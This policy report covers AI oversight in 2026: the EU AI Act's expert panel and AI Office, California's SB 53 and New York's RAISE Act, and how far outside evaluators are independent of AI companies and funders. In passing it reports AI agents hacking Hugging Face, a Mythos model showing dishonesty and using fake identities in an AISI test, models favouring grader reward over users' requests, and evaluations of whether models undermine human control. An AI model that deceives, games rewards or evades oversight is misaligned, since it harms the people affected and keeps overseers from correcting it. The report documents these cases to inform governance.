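Members serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. They need a doctorate or equivalent experience. At least four-fifths must be nationals of EU countries or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, with no more than three from any one of these countries. The panel nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, from Ireland, as chair and Nicolas Moës, from Belgium, as vice-chair. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's separate scientific panel, is also a member.

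Besides sending alerts, members of the scientific panel help the AI Office develop evaluations and decide which models have systemic risk. They can also help national authorities (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026).

During their terms, members cannot work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare their interests and those of close family members, and the Commission publishes the declarations. The AI Office can dismiss a member who breaks these rules. When the Commission appoints experts to test a model, it also considers their contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months, and any owners, managers or staff they share with one. The model's provider can object to an expert but has no veto.

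These rules allow people who used to work for AI companies to join. Miles Brundage, for example, previously worked at OpenAI.

The rules deal much more with the panel's independence from AI companies than with its independence from the Commission. In the summer of 2026, the AI Office appointed one of the panel's members, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, as its Lead Scientific Adviser. The Commission still listed Abate as a panel member in November. Abate can bring the panel's expertise into the AI Office, but could be in an awkward position if the panel voted on an alert that the AI Office did not want.

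The lack of pay may also discourage alerts. The Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors for tasks the AI Office has requested, but the rules provide no fee for an alert that members prepare on their own initiative. Most members have other jobs, so they would have to investigate a suspected danger in their spare time. They would then have to persuade 30 colleagues to support the alert.

### The special meeting of 9 October 2026

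The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about recursive self-improvement, incidents in which people lost control of models, and "monitorability". Monitorability is how well people can follow what a model is doing and why, for instance by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

The Commission's page about the panel mentions the meeting but no resulting alert or enforcement. The page dates from almost four weeks after the meeting, so the panel had had time to vote. The panel may still have issued an unpublished alert. The Commission has to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, but it can withhold confidential business information, and the rules do not expressly require it to announce an alert. The AI Office could also have raised the panel's concerns with companies privately.

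The meeting's subjects do not fit the alert procedure well. An alert has to concern a particular model and name a contact at its provider, but recursive self-improvement is a trend across several companies. Seven weeks after the meeting, AISI's directors could warn the British prime minister about this trend in general terms. The EU panel could give the AI Office similar advice, but the office would not have to respond within two weeks.

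### Periodic reviews

The Act also requires the Commission to review the rules on a schedule, as the European Commission's *Article 112* sets out:

| When | What the Commission reviews |
|---|---|
| Every year | The list of banned practices and the list of high-risk uses, such as uses in law enforcement |
| By 2 August 2028 | Whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources |
| By 2 August 2029, then every four years | The Act as a whole, including whether the EU needs a separate agency to enforce it |
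| By 2 August 2031 | How enforcement has worked |

The annual review does not cover the rules for general-purpose models, but the first one shows how slowly evidence can move through this process. The European Commission consulted member states in May and June 2025 and published its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* on 20 May 2026. It also consulted the public and studied databases of AI incidents. Most of the member states that took part saw no need to change the list of banned practices, because the bans had only applied since February 2025 and there was little experience with them.

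One member state suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or spread malware that could harm critical infrastructure. The Commission considered existing EU laws sufficient but marked the subject for further monitoring. Its reasoning may have been sound, since writing malware for criminal use is already illegal. But by the time the report appeared, the consultation was almost a year old and Claude Mythos Preview had completed AISI's simulated network attack.

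### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act, took effect in July 2026. The Commission had proposed it in November 2025. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council approved the text on 29 June, according to the Council of the European Union (2026).

The Omnibus postponed the rules for most high-risk AI systems, such as those that help select job applicants, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems built into regulated products, it moved the start from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Commission had wanted more time for technical standards to be ready.

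The amendment did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models. During the negotiations, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out that the proposed delay would not directly affect the powers in Articles 91 to 93, and the amended text keeps those powers. The duties in Article 55 and the procedure for alerts also remain in force.

The Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. These bans have applied since 2 December 2026. Lawmakers added them to the list of banned practices within about six weeks of a report in which most participating governments had seen no need to extend the list. The EU can change the Act quickly when there is enough political support, without waiting for the next scheduled review.

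### Staff and money

A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026. Only about half worked in the teams closest to enforcing the rules for advanced models, with 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

According to Lawfare, the think tank Pour Demain considered the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Even if all 38 new employees joined the two existing teams, those teams would have only 110 people. AISI already has more than 100 technical staff, even though it does not have to investigate companies or defend its decisions in court.

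*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes a "hybrid enforcement model" in which national authorities enforce many of the Act's rules. Besides its other responsibilities, the AI Office enforces the rules on transparency and banned practices for AI systems that come from the same company as the underlying model, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines.

The Commission has hired several outside specialists, including METR, to help it recognise models that could evade human oversight, as The Irish Times (2026) reported in March. Philanthropy also pays for some evaluations, such as FAR.AI's for the AI Office. Contractors let the AI Office use skills that would take years to build inside the Commission, but the Office still needs enough experts of its own to judge their results.

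The EU also funds AI safety research through its wider technology programmes. One recent set of calls covers "trustworthy AI" along with data services and other emerging technologies. Trustworthy AI can include fairness and privacy, so the budget for such a call would overstate what the EU spends on AI risk research. These grants are useful for developing new methods, but the AI Office needs contracts or its own staff when it must test a particular model within weeks.

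### Is the system too slow and too small?

The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe had responded with "silence" when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The Commission could not impose fines until 2 August, but it could have commented. Other organisations feared that the AI Office would be too cautious even after that date. In an open letter, researchers and civil society groups urged the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve".

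The main reply is that the AI Office does not have to supervise the whole industry equally. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, thinks the office should focus on the few companies with the most capable models. Soares names eight companies in connection with the Code, including Meta, which did not sign. If the 72 people in the compliance and safety teams worked only on those eight, there would be nine for each company. The AI Office can also use outside experts, and it may fix some problems faster by talking to companies than by opening a formal investigation.

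This argument is good for routine supervision but weaker for a serious dispute, because a company can afford many more lawyers and engineers than the AI Office can assign to one case. Private discussions also work best when the company believes the Commission will use its formal powers if the discussions fail.

The biggest delays are likely to come before an alert, while volunteers on the panel gather evidence, and after it, when the AI Office has to test the model. The legal deadlines are a smaller problem, since they allow only two weeks to assess an alert and interim measures can be faster still. More staff would speed up the tests. Paying panel members to investigate on their own initiative would help with the alerts, and the Commission could make that change without amending the Act.

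The Commission would face political pressure even with more staff. After it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Most of the companies with the most advanced models are American, so the Commission has to expect a similar reaction if it restricts one of them. Touzet expects the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years. The first six months end on 2 February 2027.

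## How do US states build risk research into their laws?

California and New York require the largest AI developers to produce evidence about the risks of their models. Developers have to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and tell state officials about some risks inside their companies. California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law lets officials block a model. California's legislature has to vote to change most of a developer's duties, while New York's new AI office will be able to add some itself.

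### From a veto to an expert report

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a frontier AI safety bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. He objected that it singled out the most expensive models whether or not companies used them in risky settings. California's early proposals included third-party audits and a "kill switch" for certain AI, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

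The same month, Newsom asked three experts to lead a report on how California should govern AI. They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Their working group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 sets of comments and finished the report on 17 June.

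*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose more about their models and outsiders check what they disclose. The report did not support or oppose any particular bill.

They based the case for checking partly on the history of tobacco companies, which had suppressed research into their products, and oil companies, which had not fully shared what they knew about climate change. Some commenters replied that AI companies are more open, since they publish safety reports and some release their models' weights. This is a fair point about motives, but AI companies still left large gaps in what they disclosed. In a 2024 index, 14 developers scored an average of 31% for transparency about how they reduced risks and 15% for transparency about their models' effects after release.

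The evidence changed while the group was working, so it added new findings to the final version, including the extra safeguards against weapons development that Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

### What SB 53 kept and what it left out

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, just under 15 weeks after the working group finished. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it was the first state law specifically about the safety and transparency of frontier AI. Newsom called it a blueprint for other states.

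The working group clearly influenced the law. Lawmakers cited the group's "sound principles" in the text of *SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) and repeated some of them almost word for word. The International AI Safety Report had some indirect influence too, because Bommasani and colleagues relied on its first edition for their account of AI's risks. Advocacy groups also shaped the bill. Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored it, according to a California Legislature analysis.

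| Subject | What the working group recommended or suggested | What SB 53 requires | What lawmakers left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Disclosure about training data, safety, security, testing and how people use models | A published safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Figures on use, and sources of training data, which another state law partly covers |
| Outside testing | Independent assessments, and legal protection for researchers who carry them out | Large developers describe how they use outside assessors | A duty to use outside assessors, and the protection for researchers |
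| Whistleblowers | Protection that covers dangers as well as illegal acts, and perhaps contractors as well as employees | Protection for employees who work on serious safety risks | Contractors |
| Incidents | Compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, with a narrow definition at first | Compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from the public | Power for an agency to widen the definition |
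| Which models to cover | A measure that fits the purpose of the rule, and a way to change it | Limits based on computing power and revenue, with a yearly review | Measures of danger or use, and a way to change the limits without a vote |

The biggest omission is a requirement for independent testing. A large developer could probably comply with SB 53 by disclosing that no outside assessor had examined its model. Companies can still use their terms of service to ban researchers who look for dangers. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates asked for a legal "safe harbour" from such bans.

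Lawmakers also chose thresholds that the working group had doubts about. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Bommasani and colleagues thought computing power was useful only as a first filter. They also warned that measures of company size could miss small developers with influential models, such as China's DeepSeek. SB 53's thresholds are simple and spare small companies most of the paperwork, but a model trained with less computing power could be just as dangerous and fall outside the law. California, unlike the EU, has no power to bring such a model under its rules by designating it.

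### How California learns from evidence

SB 53 deals with "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight;
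- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

Officials and the public learn about these risks in six ways:

| Source of evidence | Who receives it | Who can act on it | Can the rules change without a new vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks and reports on new models | The public | The attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its own framework or misleads people about it | Companies can revise their frameworks, but the law fixes the subjects to cover |
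| Incident reports | The Office of Emergency Services | The office and the attorney general can alert other authorities | The office can accept equivalent federal reporting rules |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | The attorney general can sue if a company does not send them | A company can choose another reasonable schedule |
| Whistleblower reports | The attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues | The attorney general can alert other authorities, and employees can sue over retaliation | No |
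| Yearly public summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports | The legislature and the governor | The legislature can amend the law | No |
| Yearly review of definitions by the Department of Technology | The legislature | The legislature can adopt the department's recommendations | No |

#### Safety frameworks

A framework describes how a large developer identifies dangerous capabilities, decides whether to release a model, protects its weights and manages risks from using the model internally. The developer must follow its framework and review it every year. If new research leads the developer to add a better test to its framework, using that test can become a legal duty without a vote in the legislature.

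Under SB 53, a company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The company therefore decides how much to promise in its framework, and the law makes those promises enforceable.

SB 53 sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company above the law's $500 million threshold. The EU's maximum is 3% for companies of that size. Smaller companies that train frontier models also have to report incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine for them if they don't.

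#### Incident reports

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

The definition is narrow. The hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, for example, would have counted only if:

- someone had died or been hurt because OpenAI lost control of the agents or an intruder gained access to the model's weights;
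- it had caused harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk;
- or the agents had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

Bommasani and colleagues had recommended starting with a narrow definition so that officials would not receive too many trivial reports. They wanted agencies to review the reports and widen the definition if necessary, but in California only the legislature can widen it.

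They also warned that organisations often fail to report incidents even when a law requires it. American aviation authorities encourage reports by offering confidentiality and limited immunity from punishment. SB 53 keeps reports out of public records but offers no immunity.

#### Internal risks

Every three months, large developers normally send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The state can therefore learn about the dangers of models that the public has never used, such as one that helps build its successor.

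The office receives only a summary of the company's own assessment, and SB 53 gives it no power to test the model or order changes. The law expressly allows officials to share incident and whistleblower reports with the federal government and state agencies, but has no similar provision for these summaries.

#### Whistleblowers

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if their company has not broken the law. Other employees can use California's general whistleblower law to report violations of SB 53.

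Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and normally inform directors and senior managers every quarter. If an employee shows in court that the company punished them partly because of a report, the company must prove that it would have acted the same way without it.

### The public computing cluster

SB 53 also includes a plan for CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster that would give more researchers access to computing power. A group of 14 people from universities, labour organisations, public-interest groups and the technology field would first design it, estimate its cost and suggest ways to pay for it. If possible, the cluster would be part of the University of California, which could accept private donations for it.

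This part of SB 53 does not take effect until lawmakers appropriate money for it, and the bill appropriated none. It is unclear whether California has funded it since. Even with funding, the group has to deliver only a design by 1 January 2027, so researchers would have to wait longer to run experiments.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to change it. She thought the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, brought the act much closer to SB 53.

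The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same definitions of a frontier model, a large developer and catastrophic risk as SB 53. It also requires similar frameworks, reports on new models and summaries of internal risks. The main differences are:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company has reason to believe an incident has happened |
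| Who receives the reports | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Money for this work | None in SB 53 | Charges on large developers |
| Power to add duties | Only the legislature | The new office can add reporting and publication duties |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one |
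| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |
| First yearly summary | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |

New York's office can respond to new evidence much more easily. For example, if the first incident reports omitted important details, the office could require companies to send more information afterwards. It can also recommend changes to the Act in its yearly report. It can share companies' summaries of internal risks with other government bodies, and companies need the office's agreement to submit those summaries less often than every three months.

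Every large developer has to file a disclosure statement with the office at least every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. The Act calls these shares "pro rata" but does not give a formula. The Department of Financial Services already charges banks and insurers for supervising them.

This should give the office steadier funding than a research institute that depends on grants. It also avoids one problem with private auditors, because a developer cannot switch to a more lenient regulator in New York. But the department specialises in finance, so it will have to recruit people who understand frontier models. California has a similar problem, since its Office of Emergency Services mainly deals with disasters. Several commenters on the working group's draft doubted that California had enough technical expertise to regulate AI.

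### Results by late 2026

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The public cannot tell how many incidents companies have reported or what officials did about them, because the individual reports are confidential and the office does not have to publish its first summary of incidents until 2027.

Frameworks and reports on new models are public. OpenAI and Anthropic have published safety documents with their latest models, and SB 53 allows developers to use such documents as the required reports. Major developers were already publishing similar documents voluntarily, so it is hard to tell how much difference the law has made. But California can now fine a large developer for leaving out required information.

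On 15 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents. He alleged that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but California also has general laws against misleading the public. The lawsuit suggests that the state will act over incidents during testing, but it doesn't necessarily show that SB 53 gave the state the power to do so.

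### Federal efforts to override state laws

By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law overriding SB 53 or the RAISE Act, despite several attempts to limit state regulation:

- In June 2025, Congress was debating a ten-year ban on state AI laws when the California working group published its report, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint*.
- In November 2025, after that attempt had failed, Republicans sought support for a new proposal to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, as Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported.
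- In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order against state AI regulation. Hochul signed the RAISE Act little more than a week later, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026). An executive order can direct federal agencies but cannot repeal a state law.
- In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan published their draft Great American AI Act, which would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

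The June draft would probably suspend much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In return, it would require audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Neither state requires such audits. Labour unions and consumer advocates joined House Democrats in opposing the draft. A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

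The main argument for overriding state laws is that companies offer the same model across the country and should not have to follow 50 sets of rules. Legislators in most states introduced AI bills in 2024, and there were hundreds in total. The federal government also has intelligence agencies and a testing centre that no state can match. Bommasani and colleagues accepted part of this argument and advised states to make their rules compatible.

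The main argument against Congress overriding state laws is that it has not created equivalent duties. The White House Accord is voluntary, so unless Congress replaced the state laws, officials would lose compulsory reports and the power to fine companies that withhold them. State laws also let politicians see how a rule works before applying it to the whole country.

The complaint that state rules conflict is weaker for frontier AI safety than for AI regulation in general, because New York copied so much of California's law. A company can use largely the same framework in both states. Both states can let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's, if the federal one is at least as strict. Congress could therefore create a common reporting system without banning state laws. The complaint would be stronger if other states passed very different rules for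 the same companies.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects differences between state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible. Trump could veto a bill he considered too strict, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds majority in each chamber. Any federal standard passed before 2029 will therefore probably have to combine duties for developers with some limits on the states.

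## Can researchers be independent of the companies and funders they rely on?

Researchers who study frontier models need access that only the developers can give, and money from companies, governments and a small number of philanthropists. They can depend less on any one funder by finding others or refusing certain donors. Their dependence on developers is harder to reduce, because neither Britain nor the United States has a law that requires companies to share unreleased models with outside testers.

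### Levels of access

What a tester can learn about a model depends on how much the developer shares:

| What the tester gets | What the tester can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | How the model treats ordinary users, and how easily they can get round its safeguards | What the model can do without safeguards, and anything about unreleased models |
| A version with some safeguards switched off | How much the model could help someone who had defeated the safeguards | How the model came to behave as it does |
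| Internal records, such as training data, monitoring logs and earlier versions of the model | How a behaviour developed, and whether the company missed warning signs | Whatever the company leaves out |
| The weights | How the model works internally, and how it behaves after someone modifies it | How the company trained and uses it, unless the tester also gets records |

Britain's AISI often tests models without some of their safeguards. In the cybersecurity challenge that went wrong in the summer of 2026, it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). This let AISI see what the models could do, but it also removed a barrier that might have stopped them from attacking real people's systems. Testers who want this kind of access therefore need good security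 of their own.

Testers can compare earlier versions of a model, called checkpoints, to find out where a problem came from and whether training is making a behaviour stronger. Joint research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, for example, found that as training went on, models could increasingly favour what they expected a grader to reward over what the user had asked for. Someone with only the finished model might notice this behaviour but not that it had grown stronger during training. In a survey response published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI reported giving outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the versions it was considering for release.

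Companies rarely give outsiders the weights of their best models, partly because anyone who stole them could run the model without restrictions. The European Commission can demand access to weights for an official evaluation. Other testers mostly have to study open-weight models, which may be several months behind the best models.

### What the agreements allow

METR, the US non-profit, assessed several companies in early 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited written reasoning, along with confidential information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. It needed the companies' approval to publish confidential information, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). This access let METR study models that the public had never used, but readers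 had to trust that the companies had not held back anything important.

OpenAI went further on 16 November 2026, when it announced that four outside organisations would work inside the company:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to undermine human control and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions.
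- Transluce, a research organisation, is spending six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, an interpretability company, is studying what happens inside OpenAI's models during training.

The rules for publication matter as much as access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms Apollo negotiated. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so publicly.

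Apollo also has the right to explain what it was unable to examine, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". Readers need this information because a report that found no problem means much less if the company withheld the relevant records.

Apollo has already used this right. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. The narrower pilot might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models could act against users, or whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it if they did.

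The pilot programme also falls short of what OpenAI had promised. Anthropic had pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz agrees but still considers it progress, because no law forced OpenAI to give outsiders access and the organisations it chose are credible.

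The four projects are not equally independent. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. Such work may make models safer, but a regulator should not treat it as an independent audit.

### The model that Anthropic withheld from AISI

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to AISI for testing. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute before a release. This version had fewer safeguards than a public product because Anthropic meant it for approved work in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

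Anthropic gave a partial explanation in its launch announcement, which said that the model was available only to "a set of US organisations" and that the company was working with the US government to offer it more widely. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI was still working with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that same week, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. However, AISI cannot learn what one company's model can do from access to another's.

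A fuller explanation emerged on 24 September. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. An American official said the aim was to secure US systems first and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". If so, US agencies had presumably finished testing Astra before AISI tested it. Anthropic declined to comment.

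According to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), the request also threatened AISI's access to Claude Opus 5.5 and two new versions of GPT-6, which the companies had launched on 22 September. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again give AISI early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) says that the companies and Trump's representatives did not immediately comment.

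It is unclear whether the White House made its request before Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, so Anthropic may have been following American policy or may have decided by itself to start with American customers. Outsiders also cannot rule out that it was reacting to AISI's report on the testing incident, published four weeks before the launch, in which an earlier Mythos model was the main offender. No public evidence supports this, and in October Anthropic published its own assessment, which called the model's behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". But a tester who depends on a company's goodwill always has some reason to worry about criticising it.

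The dispute shows that AISI needs the American government's cooperation as well as the companies'. A British law requiring testing before a model is released in Britain might not have helped, because Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 there. An agreement between the two governments would be more useful, for instance one that let AISI and the US testing centre examine new models together, as they did with China's Kimi K3.

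### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Outside evaluators also depend on employees who can explain a company's records and point out what is missing. In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about how freely employees can do this.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face hack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact during its independent review. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. The three published a letter on 8 October, and OpenAI responded the next day.

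OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not publish the details.

Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the researchers gave different accounts of what OpenAI had told them. Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang said that the company had accused her of opening an executive's email. She said that OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and that she had asked the IT department to remove it. Balesni blamed the dismissals on a conflict between safety and OpenAI's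 short-term interests. All three denied leaking concerns to the press about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model.

Neither side has published enough evidence to settle the matter. A company can have good reasons to dismiss someone who mishandles confidential information, and privacy may limit what it can say about former employees. The accusation against Wang had nothing to do with METR, which makes it less likely that all three lost their jobs over outside evaluation. But if Korbak's account is accurate, it is worrying, because an evaluator cannot learn much from employees who fear losing their jobs for answering frankly.

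The letter also warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access. OpenAI kept working with METR, which was one of the four organisations in November's programme. The concern about auditors' access looks more reasonable now that Apollo has complained about its own.

The whistleblower protection in California's SB 53 does not list outside evaluators as recipients of reports, so an employee who reports a danger to an evaluator such as METR may have less protection than one who reports it to the authorities.

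### Does company money influence research?

A company can influence research by funding the questions it prefers or refusing to renew a grant after an unwelcome finding, even if it never asks anyone to falsify a result. Researchers who expect to lose funding this way may avoid some subjects altogether.

Medicine provides some of the best evidence. Andreas Lundh and colleagues compared drug and medical device studies with and without industry funding in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review that the medical research network Cochrane published in 2017. Industry-funded studies were 27% more likely to report that a product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Standard measures of study quality did not explain the difference.

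Companies can also fund research that shifts blame from their products to other causes. In the 1960s, an American sugar industry group paid Harvard researchers to write a review that blamed heart disease on fat and played down the role of sugar. The researchers published the review in 1967 without disclosing the payment.

Technology companies fund many of the academics who study AI. *The Grey Hoodie Project*, a 2021 paper by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, examined the funding of computer science professors at four leading North American universities. More than half of those whose funding could be traced had received money directly from large technology companies. This is evidence of financial ties but not of biased results. A study like Lundh's, comparing the conclusions of AI risk research with and without company funding, would be more informative.

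The direction of any bias is also harder to predict in AI than in medicine. A company might want its models to look safe so that customers will buy them, but dramatic warnings can make a product seem powerful. The former minister Darren Jones noted in City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* that some critics dismiss such warnings as "marketing hype" before a stock market listing.

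Companies' influence over which subjects get studied is probably a bigger problem than distorted results. A company has good reason to pay for research that makes its models more reliable, because this improves its product. It has less reason to fund work on whether governments should delay those models. The Alignment Project, which accepts money from four AI companies, is partly protected from this problem because AISI runs it, but it still funds alignment research, which companies already have reason to support.

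Jobs can create conflicts of interest too. Matt Clifford chaired ARIA, a British public research agency, when he accepted a job at Anthropic. Both organisations back the Alignment Project. In a letter of 4 September 2026 published by the House of Commons, the committee chair Chi Onwurah described Clifford's plan to keep both roles as "a clear conflict of interest". She asked when the government would consider a conflict too serious to manage by having someone step back from particular decisions. Clifford announced three days later that he would leave ARIA.

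### Do a few philanthropists have too much influence?

Most philanthropists do not sell AI models, so the main concern about them is instead that one funder, Coefficient Giving, provides most of the foundation money. If its staff think a subject is unimportant, researchers may struggle to find another funder for it.

The same funders also pay for work closer to politics. In October 2023 Politico reported that Coefficient had funded a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics feared that the fellows would draw attention to human extinction and away from current harms such as discrimination. Coefficient also supports the news site Transformer and FAR.AI, which is developing tests for the EU AI Office. An official could hear similar views from a researcher, an adviser and a journalist without realising that they share a funder, though none of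 this proves that Coefficient tells anyone what to say.

According to Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation in October 2026 because it objected to a researcher's public statements. The company that runs the fund's grant process also avoids supporting work likely to "inflame and coarsen" the public debate about AI. A donor can reasonably refuse to pay for abusive or violent messages, but a vague rule may also discourage sharp criticism, especially when researchers have few other funders.

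Some philanthropists have also had financial interests in AI companies. When Anthropic announced its first large investment round in May 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor. Other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic. All four now fund AI safety, directly or through their foundations. They may since have sold or given away some of their shares, but the investments are still relevant to assessing their influence on policy.

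Defenders of philanthropy can point out that foundations can fund work no company would want, and that they supported this research for years before governments set up institutes. Philanthropists also disagree with one another. Tallinn wants to restrict AI, for example, while much of Schmidt's money goes to promoting faster progress.

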